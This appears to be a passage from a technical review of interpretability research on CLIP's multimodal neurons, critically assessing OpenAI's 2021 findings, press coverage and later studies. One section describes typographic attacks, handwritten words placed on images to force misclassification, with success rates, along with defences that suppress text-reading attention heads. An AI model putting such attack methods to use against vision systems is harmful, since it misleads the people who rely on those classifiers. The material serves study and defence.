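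## The person and concept neurons OpenAI reported in CLIP in 2021

In March 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported that CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, has neurons that respond to a subject whether it is pictured or written. Google's cat neuron had responded to pictures, and OpenAI's earlier sentiment neuron to text. Goh and colleagues compared the CLIP neurons to human cells that fire for both a celebrity's photograph and her written name.

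### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length, so comparing the lists measures how closely an image and a text match. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the encoders on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). At each step the encoders processed 32,768 pairs, and training pushed each image's list towards the list for its own text and away from the lists for the other 32,767 texts.

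For a given image, the model converts its similarity to each text into a probability:

probability of text j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Here sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the image and text j, multiplied by a scale that the model learns. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct text's probability. Suppose a batch has three texts, and an image has scaled similarities of 4 to its own text and 2 and 1 to the others. The correct text gets a probability of about 84 per cent and the loss is 0.17. If all three similarities were equal, the probability would be 33 per cent and the loss 1.10. Training also matches each text against all the images in the same way.

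The trained model can classify photographs without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. A user encodes the photograph and descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a bus", then picks the description whose encoding is closest to the photograph's. CLIP matched the accuracy of a standard 50-layer network on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that network had been trained on.

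Captioning a photograph takes different knowledge from giving it an ImageNet label. Goh and colleagues point out that someone captioning a photograph taken at a stadium has to recognise the sport and perhaps the players. The choice of data probably helped too, because Radford and colleagues collected image-text pairs whose text included one of 500,000 search terms. These terms included the titles of popular Wikipedia articles, so famous people and fictional characters should have been well represented.

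Goh and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four versions of CLIP. They concentrated on RN50x4, where this layer has about 2,560 neurons, counting each channel as one neuron. The text encoder plays no part in how these neurons respond, so a neuron that "responds to the word spider" is responding to a picture of the written word.

### The Spider-Man neuron

Neuron 244 in this layer responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, spider-themed icons and the written word "spider". It also responds to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics. For contrast, Goh and colleagues show a neuron in the older image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

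Team members Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh discovered the Spider-Man neuron while looking through the images that activated each neuron most. The team also used feature visualization, and rendered English words as images to see which ones each neuron responded to most. They chose a neuron's label after looking at hundreds of images that activated it. This evidence is more varied than Google's for its cat neuron, but it still consists mainly of inputs that made the neuron fire.

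Feature visualization needed a new version, because a neuron that responds to faces, logos and words may produce an image that muddles them together. The team first trained a linear classifier on activations in the network's lower layers to distinguish images of a chosen theme, such as faces, from ordinary photographs. They then optimised an image x to make this quantity as large as possible:

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

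g(x) is the list of lower-layer activations, f(g(x)) is the neuron's activation, and w is the classifier's list of weights. The gradient ∇f measures how strongly each lower-layer activation affects the neuron, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The second term therefore rewards activations that both excite the neuron and indicate the theme. With the theme set to faces, neurons for emotions produced smiling, crying and wide-eyed faces. But the researchers chose the theme, so such a picture shows what kind of face would excite the neuron, and not whether the neuron responds mainly to faces.

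The team sorted the neurons they could label into families, including people, emotions, regions, religions, brands, art styles and holidays. A "yellow" neuron fired for the colour and for the written words "banana" and "lemon". For 64 neurons in RN50x4 (2.5 per cent), the five written words that produced the strongest responses were all related to places. Many others responded to words that only suggest a place, such as "hockey" for Canada, so the team estimated that about 4 per cent of neurons were regional, or as many as 8 per cent on a looser definition.

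### The Trump neuron

Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. The neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to political messages such as "The Wall". The researchers studied it more carefully than the Spider-Man neuron by looking at its full range of activations.

They divided that range into equal intervals and drew a fixed number of images from each, checking millions of images to fill the extreme intervals. Nick Cammarata, also on the team, then sorted about 650 images into categories by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. More than 90 per cent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Neurons produce extreme activations far more often than a bell curve would predict, and on a bell curve a value that high would practically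 never occur.

The team also searched Google Images for 11 people "giving a speech at a microphone" and kept only clear photographs of each person's face. The neuron responded most strongly to Trump and more weakly to his vice-president, Mike Pence, and his former adviser Steve Bannon. Keeping the setting the same was a good precaution, because a neuron that only detected politicians at microphones would have responded about equally to all the politicians tested.

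The neuron had strongly negative values for rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the researchers collected 20 more from an image search without checking their activations first. Most of these had values between −3 and −6 standard deviations. But the ReLU at the end of the layer sets all negative values to zero, so the rest of the network cannot use this neuron to distinguish a picture of King from any other picture with a negative value.

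### Why the plot shows precision but not recall

Goh and colleagues warn that plots like the one for the Trump neuron show precision but not recall. Suppose a collection has a million images, of which 1,000 are related to Trump, and they are distributed like this:

| Activation (standard deviations) | Images | Related to Trump | Share related to Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | 100 | 95 | 95% |
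| 10 to 30 | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |
| Below 10 | 994,900 | 405 | 0.04% |

With a threshold of 30 standard deviations, this invented neuron has a precision of 95 per cent but a recall of only 9.5 per cent. The plot would probably show none of the 405 images in the bottom row, because a sample of 50 images from that row would have only about a 2 per cent chance of including any of them. Lowering the threshold to 10 would raise recall to about 60 per cent but reduce precision to 12 per cent. The real figures could be much better, but a neuron like this one would also fit the description "over 90 per cent above 30 standard deviations".

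The photographs from the image search give some information about recall, because they were chosen for showing Trump and not for making the neuron fire. But they all show his face clearly, so they cannot show how often the neuron misses a caricature or his written name. The team also did not compare the neuron with a classifier that used the whole layer to detect Trump, although OpenAI had made that kind of comparison for sentiment in 2017.

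The team also sorted more than 400 images for what it called the "East Africa neuron", which responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", again without seeing the activations. The strongest activations were for flags, country names and other clear national associations. Medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. The neuron's name therefore fits its strongest responses better than its typical ones.

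### How many of the neurons have one meaning

To estimate how common interpretable neurons were, Goh and colleagues examined 50 neurons from the layer. They judged 38 (76 per cent) interpretable. Another nine (18 per cent) were polysemantic, responding to several things the researchers could recognise. They could not explain the remaining three (6 per cent).

With a sample this small, the share of interpretable neurons in the layer could plausibly be from 64 to 88 per cent. That range accounts for sampling error, but not for mistakes in judging the neurons. The researchers say that single neurons seemed easier to interpret than random directions, but they call this their "qualitative experience" and give no figures. A blind comparison would have been valuable here, because when Bolukbasi and colleagues tested BERT, people found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons.

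Some of CLIP's polysemantic neurons respond to things with similar names. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The team call these "conjoined" neurons. The concepts in a conjoined neuron overlap in one respect, such as spelling, and the neuron also responds to other things related to each concept. In contrast, researchers found no feature shared by the cats and cars that activate one of InceptionV1's neurons.

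Goh and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the overlap. It might be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet distinguish the words, or the words might still be hard to distinguish in some images, such as those with very large lettering. Sharing a neuron might also be an efficient way to store concepts, in line with the superposition hypothesis. They do not rule out coincidence, because two concepts can resemble each other in many ways and a researcher who looks for a link will often find one.

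### People and places without a neuron

The vast majority of people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own. Goh and colleagues write that CLIP represents them with combinations of neurons, often ones related to the person. The Trump neuron, for example, helps to represent Mike Pence. They found no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, the subject of the best-known single-neuron recording in humans, but they found one for the sitcom *Friends* that fires for her.

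Different models have neurons for different people. Whether a person gets one seems to depend on how often they appear in the training data and how strongly people react to them. The team suspect that a model trained on data from 2016 instead of 2019 would also have had a neuron for Hillary Clinton. Among regions, every model had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom and seemed to include it in a neuron for Europe.

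OpenAI found no neuron for San Francisco, although its announcement said that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken there, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. The researchers could not explain this as a simple combination of concepts such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the network stored the information as a direction in its activations or in some more complicated form.

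### "Topic feature" or "concept neuron"

Goh and colleagues reject the name "grandmother neuron" because the CLIP neurons also respond to associated things. The Barack Obama neuron fires for Michelle Obama, and a "morning" neuron fires for pictures of breakfast. They are also wary of "concept neuron", a term some neuroscientists use, because it might encourage people to read too much into artificial neurons. They prefer to think of these neurons as the visual equivalent of a "topic feature", a quantity in a language model that is high for a family of related words. A football feature, for instance, might be high for "goal", "referee" and "penalty".

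Neuron 244's response to an ordinary spider is an error if the neuron is a Spider-Man detector, but not if it represents a topic that includes things associated with him. The topic description fits the evidence better but is harder to disprove, because almost anything that excites a neuron has some association with its main subject.

Some of the associations are prejudiced. OpenAI reported a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and another neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Goh and colleagues checked one such association using the whole layer. They recorded its activations for pictures of written words and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. Among words that did not contain "terror", "Muslims" was the closest to "Terrorist", with a cosine similarity of 0.52, so the bias was not an artifact of choosing one neuron.

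### How the announcement and the press described the neurons

OpenAI opened its announcement with the Halle Berry cell and suggested that abstraction might be a mechanism shared by artificial and natural vision. It described the neurons as responding to clusters of ideas and discussed the absence of a San Francisco neuron, but did not mention that CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognises. People who read only the announcement could easily have overestimated how much of CLIP's knowledge is held in dedicated neurons.

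In the Fortune article *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you*, Kahn (2021) wrote that individual neurons "can encode a particular concept" and connected them to "grandmother" neurons, a comparison the researchers had rejected. Kahn also reported that many neurons fired for several concepts and that some expected neurons were missing, giving more qualifications than most coverage of the 2012 cat neuron did. But he wrote that CLIP had no neuron for "city" or "California", whereas OpenAI had said only that San Francisco did not seem to break down into such concepts. He also wrote that the Halle Berry cell fired when the patient "heard" her name, although the 2005 experiment used her written name.

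Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) reported, citing Goh, that a majority of CLIP's neurons showed evidence of responding across photographs, sketches and text. The published sample does not establish this, because it counted neurons that the researchers could interpret, and a neuron that responds only to photographs of dogs would also be interpretable. Goh also told Axios that the brain and systems like CLIP "seem to be converging" on a similar way of organising information. The evidence for this was a resemblance between some of CLIP's neurons and some human cells, which does not show how similar the two systems are overall.

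The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* made the neurons sound unique to CLIP and people, but Goh and colleagues had written that earlier models might contain similar undiscovered neurons. RN50x4 has neurons for three African regions, which The Decoder reported as CLIP dividing Africa into only three regions. The researchers had warned against concluding that the model could not represent individual countries, since it could do so with combinations of neurons.

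### Recognising ImageNet classes with three neurons each

Goh and colleagues also studied how the neurons work together, because a neuron's responses do not show whether it contributes to CLIP's output. They fitted a linear classifier to ImageNet's 1,000 classes and restricted it to an average of about three neurons per class. The correct class was among the classifier's top five predictions for 56.4 per cent of images, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing.

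This is impressive for so few neurons, but three per class are not enough for good performance. In the team's later tests with written words, the classifier's first guess was right for 74.2 per cent of unaltered images. Counting only the first guess is a harder standard than allowing five.

A single neuron could count as evidence for several classes. One neuron for birds counted towards bald eagles, magpies, jays and other species, and one for dogs counted towards huskies and papillons. A classifier needs additional neurons to tell a husky from a papillon if the dog neuron responds equally to both. The experiment therefore tested small groups of neurons. It also tested what a new classifier could learn from them using labels, not how CLIP itself matches images with text.

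### How several neurons represent an emotion

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP's image encoder has emotion neurons. To find out how CLIP matches images to the other words, Goh and colleagues used the connections between its two encoders. They approximated the score for an image and a text as:

score = (x_imageᵀ W x_text) / (|x_image| |x_text|)

x_image is the list of neuron activations for the image, x_text is the text encoder's list for the text, and W is a table of weights that comes from CLIP itself. For a fixed text, multiplying W by x_text gives one weight for each image neuron, much like the weights in a linear classifier. Nobody has to fit these weights to labelled images.

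Suppose the text "I feel jealous" gives a "success" neuron a weight of 0.6, a "grumpy" neuron 0.5 and a "smile" neuron −0.1. An image of a grumpy face with signs of success activates them at 2, 3 and 0, so it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.7 before the division. An image of a smiling face with the same signs of success activates them at 2, 0 and 3 and scores 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.9, so it matches the text less well.

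The team calculated such weights for many emotion words, using prompts such as "I am feeling" followed by the word, then fitted a model to pick out the few neurons that best distinguished each emotion. "Jealous" combined the success and grumpy neurons, "bored" the relaxed and grumpy neurons, and "surprised" the celebration and shock neurons. Some combinations were troubling, as "confident" included a neuron for being overweight and "pressured" included one for Asian culture.

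These combinations are simpler than what CLIP computes. The method was designed to keep only a few neurons for each word, and the researchers removed by hand those that responded to pairs of letters or words. The formula also ignores an attention step that weights each part of the image. Goh and colleagues call the approximation "somewhat extreme".

The OpenAI researchers therefore checked this by changing neurons directly. For each emotion combination they published, they took the neuron with the largest weight, gave the network a blank image, and raised that neuron's activation. The score for the matching emotion word rose each time.

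Of the experiments on how CLIP uses its neurons, only this one changed a single neuron and left the others alone. It shows that changing each of these neurons can shift CLIP's output in the expected direction. The team did not report how large the increases were or whether other words' scores also rose. For example, raising the grumpy neuron should favour both "jealous" and "bored". A blank image is also an unusual input, and the team did not test whether CLIP could still recognise the emotions in real photographs with the neurons removed.

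They also searched in the other direction, for the text that best matched a given neuron. The results for the "happy" neuron included "smile" and "happiness" among much nonsense, and those for the "shocked" neuron included "omg!". This supports the labels with evidence from the text encoder, which played no part in choosing them. But the team hand-picked the published examples from a set of 28.

### Misclassification caused by written words

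Alec Radford, who had worked on the sentiment neuron, noticed that CLIP was learning to read and suggested testing whether written words could mislead it. Goh and colleagues put handwritten labels on household objects and found that the labels often changed how CLIP classified the objects. They called this a "typographic attack".

They then measured how often such attacks worked on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They wrote the same text at eight fixed places on every photograph, and counted a success if the target class became the classifier's first choice when it had not been before. Their results for four of the attacks were:

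| Text written on the image | Target class | How the team found the attack | Pixels changed (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | Looking through neurons | 7.59 | 95.4 |
| shark | Great white shark | Trying class names | 8.33 | 62.2 |
| meow | Siamese cat | Looking through neurons | 8.44 | 46.5 |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | Looking through neurons | 6.99 | 36.4 |

The neuron labels were useful for finding attacks on the classifier. The neuron for waste containers also responded to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage", and writing "trash" on a photograph nearly always made the classifier choose "waste container". The neuron for piggy banks responded to "price", "cheap" and "$". Someone who had looked only at photographs of piggy banks might not have thought to try dollar signs.

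Text written on a picture changes the input to the whole network and could change the activations of hundreds of neurons. OpenAI wrote that "forcing the finance neuron to fire" could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank, but the researchers did this by writing dollar signs on the picture, which presumably activated other neurons too. To test the finance neuron's role, they could have added the dollar signs while holding that neuron at its value for the unaltered picture. If the classifier still chose "piggy bank", other neurons would have been enough to cause the error.

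Even when an attack succeeded, CLIP may still have detected the original object. In one example, the classifier's first choice for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5 per cent. After the team wrote "pizza" on the photograph eight times, "pizza" had 83.7 per cent, but "Chihuahua" still ranked third. The classifier had to divide its probability among ImageNet's classes, and none of them describes a chihuahua with "pizza" written on it.

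Later work traced this kind of error to groups of components in other versions of CLIP. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) studied five CLIP models whose image encoders were transformers. These encoders divide an image into patches and collect information from them in a summary token that represents the whole image. The researchers wrote misleading words on ImageNet photographs and fitted linear classifiers to the summary token after each layer to identify the word. Classifiers fitted to the early layers rarely identified it correctly, but accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the network and passed 99 per cent at the end.

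Hufe and colleagues then ranked the attention heads by how much of their attention went to patches with writing. Starting at the top of the ranking, they disabled heads by stopping them from adding information to the summary token. They kept a head disabled only if this reduced the errors, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point. They disabled at most 10.1 per cent of a model's heads. On images from 100 ImageNet classes with misleading words, accuracy rose by between 16.7 and 22.1 points, while accuracy on the unaltered images changed by less than one point. On a test set that included photographs of real misleading labels, one model's accuracy rose from 54.4 to 71.0 per cent.

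In these models, the errors depended on a group of heads that carry information about writing in general. RN50x4 is a convolutional network whose only attention layer is at the end, so this explanation may not apply to it. But the result is a good reason not to attribute a mistake about piggy banks to the finance neuron alone.

Written words still mislead much newer systems. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of the problem in household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 per cent. Researchers are also still working on defences for CLIP. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes one that uses a sparse transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder.

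## How CLIP's concept neurons fared in later tests

Goh and colleagues did not measure how much CLIP depends on the neurons they described. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt studied versions of CLIP with a transformer image encoder in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024). They found that deleting neurons is a poor way to tell what those neurons contribute.

### Three routes from a neuron to the output

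Their main test model, ViT-B/32, has 12 layers and keeps a residual stream (a list of numbers) for each image patch and for the summary token. Each layer has attention heads followed by about 3,000 feed-forward neurons. After the last layer, the model projects the summary token's residual stream into the space where it compares images with text.

A neuron affects the output most directly through the summary token alone. It adds to that token's list of numbers, and its contribution stays there until the final projection. This direct effect is nearly the same for every image, so it hardly helps CLIP distinguish between images.

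A neuron that fires on a patch also adds numbers to that patch's list, and attention heads in later layers carry them to the summary token. Gandelsman and colleagues call this the second-order effect and calculate it as:

contribution = Σ (pᵢ × aᵢ) × (P W w)

The sum covers every patch i and every attention head in the later layers. pᵢ is the neuron's activation on patch i, and aᵢ is the share of a head's attention that goes to that patch when the head updates the summary token. w is the list of numbers the neuron adds per unit of activation, W is the head's table of weights, and P is the final projection. Only the first bracket depends on the image.

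Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a patch that shows a boat and 0 everywhere else. One later head gives that patch half of its attention and another gives it a tenth, so the neuron's attention-weighted activation is 2 for the first head and 0.4 for the second. If the neuron's output weights match the word "yacht" with a strength of 0.3 after passing through the first head and 0.1 after the second, the neuron adds 2 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 to the image's match with "yacht".

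A neuron's total effect is the change in the model's output when researchers alter the neuron's activation and then run the rest of the model. It includes both of these routes and the neuron's influence on later neurons and on where later heads attend.

### Why deletion shows so little

As in other networks, many neurons in CLIP carry the same concept, and later layers can compensate when one of them is deleted. Suppose two neurons each add 2 to an image's match with "boat", and a later layer adds 1 whenever their total falls below 3. Deleting one neuron lowers the match from 4 to 2 + 1 = 3, so the neuron appears to contribute 1 instead of 2. If the next-best description scores 2.5, the model still chooses "boat".

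To see how much this matters, the researchers replaced the contributions of all the neurons in layer 9 with their averages and measured accuracy on ImageNet. They tested the total effect by changing the activations while the model ran, so later layers could respond. They tested the attention route by letting the model run as usual and replacing only that route's contribution to the final result. The intact model classifies roughly 60 per cent of the images correctly.

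| What the researchers averaged out in layer 9 | Accuracy left (%) | Variation along one direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons' total effect | 52.3 | 11.0 |
| Their contribution through later attention heads | 29.6 | 48.2 |

CLIP therefore kept most of its accuracy without the information a whole layer of neurons normally provides about an image. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two results to self-repair, which other researchers had described in language models. Part of the gap may instead arise because the total effect includes routes through later neurons that could partly cancel the attention route even in the intact model.

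The lower figure measures how much these neurons contributed while the rest of CLIP behaved as if they were still there. The 52.3 per cent figure is the better measure of whether CLIP can work without the layer. Both figures cover thousands of neurons at once, and in a larger version of CLIP, the worst loss from averaging out one layer's attention route was smaller.

### What a single neuron adds

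The contribution through attention is easier to describe neuron by neuron. Each neuron's contribution mattered on less than 2 per cent of images. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers kept the contribution on the images where it was largest and replaced it with its average on all the others. ImageNet's test images are divided equally among 1,000 classes, so 2 per cent of them equals 20 full classes, and the neurons may be less specialised than the low percentage makes them sound.

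On the images where it matters, a neuron pushes CLIP's output in roughly the same direction each time. CLIP places images and text in one space, so the researchers could describe that direction in words. They looked for a few texts whose weighted sum came close to it:

direction ≈ γ₁ × text₁ + γ₂ × text₂ + …

The texts came from 30,000 common English words or from about 28,000 picture descriptions written by ChatGPT. For neuron 4, the top words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which could all relate to winter. For neuron 2914, they were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images it contributed to most included cars and boats. Its top descriptions mentioned a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a celebrity endorsement and the folds of a Bullmastiff's neck.

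The researchers give neurons like this one as examples of polysemantic neurons. The single label "luxury" would cover the yacht, the limousine and the suit, but not the motorhome or the dog's neck. A short label also leaves out a good deal. The researchers needed 128 texts per neuron to come close to CLIP's original accuracy, though some of those texts may only make up for a poor match between pictures and words.

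They then used these mixtures to fool the model. If the neurons that help CLIP recognise deer also respond to some unrelated object, adding that object to a picture of a dog might make CLIP see a deer. The researchers took the 100 neurons most relevant to each choice between two classes, collected the words those neurons shared with the wrong class, and had a language model turn the words into picture descriptions. An image generator then drew the pictures. They removed pictures that showed the wrong class or lacked the right one, and counted how many of 100 pictures CLIP misclassified:

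| Picture shows | CLIP's mistake | Words from relevant neurons | Words from random neurons | Words CLIP finds most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird | Frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Ship | Automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship | Truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse | Automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last column is a control that uses words CLIP's text encoder places closest to the difference between the two classes, chosen without using any neurons. The neuron-based attacks did better in every case, so the mixtures do affect how CLIP classifies pictures. But CLIP still classified most of the pictures correctly, and each attack relied on 100 neurons.

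The neurons that Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2021 are in the last convolutional layer of a different kind of network from the one in these tests. Only one attention layer comes between those neurons and the output, so later layers have little opportunity to make up for a missing neuron, although other neurons in the same layer might still carry the same information. The mixtures in layer 9 also don't prove that the Spider-Man neuron is a mixture, because CLIP may combine information differently in its final layer.

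### Testing whether people understand CLIP's units

Goh and colleagues had examined 50 neurons themselves and judged 38 of them (76 per cent) interpretable. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, instead gave paid participants a task with right and wrong answers. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to pick which of two new images activated it strongly.

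The researchers tested nine vision models, choosing 84 units at random from each and collecting 30 answers per unit. Two of the models were versions of CLIP, one convolutional and one a transformer, trained on 400 million captioned images. The researchers excluded volunteers who failed obvious questions or answered implausibly fast, which left 76,000 answers.

Volunteers shown photographs as examples were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. CLIP's units were no easier for them than those of GoogLeNet, the much older network, also called InceptionV1, that contains the neuron for cats and cars. Optimised images helped less than photographs in every model where the researchers tried them. OpenAI had used both kinds of image to label CLIP's neurons.

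The 80 per cent is a share of correct answers, whereas OpenAI's 76 per cent is a share of neurons, so the two are not directly comparable. If volunteers understood some units perfectly and guessed on the rest, a score of 80 per cent would mean that they understood 60 per cent of the units, because half of their guesses on the other 40 per cent would be right. They might equally have partly understood every unit.

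A volunteer can also pass the test without recognising a concept. Matching colours or textures may be enough, and a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would be easy to get right if its nine examples included both. But the test may also underrate CLIP. All the images came from ImageNet, which has no classes for particular people, so they may not have included a good example of Trump for a Trump neuron to respond to.

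The scores fell sharply when the researchers made the new images even slightly less extreme. They tested this with the convolutional CLIP and a similar network trained on ImageNet's labels. In the first version, the strongly activating image was among the unit's very strongest. In the next version, it was at the 99th percentile, so 1 per cent of images activated the unit more. Volunteers who saw optimised examples then did little better than chance. Units that were easy in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

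This supports what OpenAI's own Trump and "East Africa" plots suggested, that a neuron's strongest activations may give a misleading idea of its ordinary ones. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair because moderate activations might belong to a separate kind of response. They doubted this because each unit's activations formed one smooth hump. But two overlapping kinds of response can also form one hump, as can happen with the overlapping topic ranges that Haider and colleagues found in language models. Either way, the drop shows that a person who has seen only the strongest examples can't predict the rest.

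One result supports OpenAI's choice of neurons. In both versions of CLIP, units in later layers were clearly easier to understand than units in earlier ones. This pattern was much weaker in the same designs trained on ImageNet alone. The researchers sampled units from across the depth of each network, so the 80 per cent may understate how well people would do on CLIP's final layer.

### CLIP's units compared with sparse-autoencoder features

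If single units mix concepts, a sparse autoencoder's features might be clearer. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, compared the two in a large transformer version of CLIP. They scored each unit or feature by how similar the images that activate it are:

score = Σ (aₙ × aₘ × sₙₘ) / Σ (aₙ × aₘ)

Both sums cover all pairs of different images, n and m. aₙ is the unit's activation on image n, rescaled so that its lowest value on the test images is 0 and its highest is 1. sₙₘ is the similarity of the two images according to DINOv2, a separate vision model. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but that could not produce the scores near 1 that it reports for features that are inactive on most images.)

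Suppose there are three images, two of cats and one of a bus. The cat images have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to the bus image.

| Rescaled activations (cat, cat, bus) | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.80 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.38 |

The first unit responds only to cats and gets a high score. The second gets a low score because it responds to one cat and the bus. The third unit also responds most strongly to cats, but none of its activations is near zero. Every pair therefore contributes to its score, which is close to 0.33, the plain average for all the pairs.

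At CLIP's final output, the original units scored 0.0135 on average. The team trained two types of autoencoder with as many features as there were units, and those features averaged 0.12 and 0.16. The best features scored 0.57 and 0.82, while the best original unit scored about 0.01. Widening the autoencoders raised the best scores, up to 1.00 for the widest.

The difference is large, but the original units' scores are suspiciously uniform, varying by only about 0.0002 around the average. These units can be positive or negative and, like the third unit in the table, are probably seldom near their lowest value. If so, they would all score about the same as a random pair of images, whatever their strongest images had in common. The size of the features' advantage also depends on which model is used to measure similarity. With a smaller CLIP model, the original units averaged 0.48 and the features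 0.59, which reduced the advantage from roughly tenfold to 1.2-fold.

The team checked the score against human judgement by showing people the 16 strongest images for each of two units and asking which set looked more alike and more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs, people agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was only 56 per cent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 66 per cent when they differed by 0.1 to 0.2. The average feature's lead over the average original unit falls in or near that range. The score therefore identifies the clearest features well but is less informative about typical ones.

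The original units in this comparison were entries in the summary token's residual stream, or in the final list of numbers that CLIP compares with text. Elhage and colleagues argue that such entries are unlikely to match single concepts, and that neurons directly after a ReLU, like those OpenAI studied in 2021, are better candidates. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that an autoencoder would have found a clearer Trump feature than OpenAI's neuron. The autoencoder features also reproduced only 67 to 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's final output.

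Pach and colleagues also steered single features in LLaVA, a model that passes the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised a feature for pencils, the poem took on more of a pencil's attributes until it was only about pencils. When they lowered a feature for knives, LLaVA stopped mentioning the knives in a photograph but still described the strawberries beside them.

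In a larger test, they raised 1,000 features one at a time, asked LLaVA to name what was in the white image in one word, and used CLIP to score how well that word matched the images that activate the feature. The score rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, a random picture and class name score 0.185, and a correct pair scores 0.283. So changing one feature can often control what the model reports seeing. But each feature is a direction made up of many CLIP units, and the researchers changed it at every patch of the image. They did not report the same test on CLIP's original units, so the results don't show whether the autoencoder was necessary.

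### Where CLIP processes written words

The 2021 neurons were striking partly because they responded to written words as well as pictures. Hufe and colleagues, who traced errors caused by written words to a small group of attention heads, also measured how each step in a layer affects information about the written word and the object. They fitted linear classifiers to the summary token before and after each step. Attention steps made both the word and the object easier to identify, while the feed-forward neurons tended to make them harder to identify. The researchers suggest that the neurons compress or discard information. The neurons may also rearrange it into a form that a linear classifier can't decode but the rest of the network can still use.

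One attention head in the smallest model nearly worked as a text detector. Its attention to image patches was higher when the image contained added text, and the amount of attention distinguished these images from ordinary ones with an area under the curve of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance. Some ordinary photographs on which the head was unusually active turned out to contain watermarks or copyright notices, so these apparent errors were correct detections.

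To test whether these heads cause the errors, the team set how much of each head's attention went to the summary token, leaving the rest for the patches. CLIP chose the written word over the object less often as they shifted more attention away from the patches. In a version of CLIP adapted to diagnose skin lesions, misleading words lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, and disabling the heads restored up to 19 points.

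*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* separates the two kinds of processing further. The researchers divided the output of each late attention head into sparse features and looked at which images activated them. Some features responded to similar-looking images, such as photographs of mallards, and others to images that had nothing in common except writing. Many heads had mostly one kind of feature. The researchers called the heads at one extreme "lexical" and left heads with a less clear pattern unclassified.

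They then made the lexical heads ignore the image patches. On photographs of objects with misleading labels attached, average accuracy across five CLIP models rose from 45.6 to 82.4 per cent, compared with 63.7 per cent for Hufe and colleagues' method. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by one point. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large almost eliminated that drop, but accuracy on the labelled objects then rose only to 76.8 per cent.

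These CLIP models can therefore lose much of their ability to read text and still recognise what an image shows. This is compatible with neurons that respond to both words and pictures, because a neuron that comes after both kinds of head could combine their outputs. A Spider-Man neuron might then still respond to his costume after it stopped responding to his name, though neither team tested this.

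### Deleting a person neuron

The most direct test of a person neuron would be to delete it and see whether CLIP still recognises the person. Goh and colleagues did not report doing this for Trump or anyone else, and neither did the later papers led by Gandelsman, Zimmermann, Pach and Hufe.

The effect of deleting a neuron is hard to predict, even in the simplified version of CLIP's scoring that Goh and colleagues used, where each neuron adds an amount to an image's match with a text. Suppose a photograph of Trump scores 9 for "Donald Trump", with 5 from the Trump neuron and 4 from neurons for things such as politicians and flags. It scores 6 for "Mike Pence", with 2 from the Trump neuron, which also helps to represent Pence, and 4 from other neurons. Deleting the Trump neuron would tie the two names at 4. If the other neurons had added 6 instead of 4 for "Donald Trump", that name would still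 win by 6 to 4 after the deletion, and the Trump neuron would look unnecessary.

A good version of the experiment would therefore record how much the scores change as well as whether the answer changes. It would also include caricatures and written names, because a neuron that is unnecessary for recognizing clear photographs might be essential for recognizing these.

### Neurons that respond to images and text in other models

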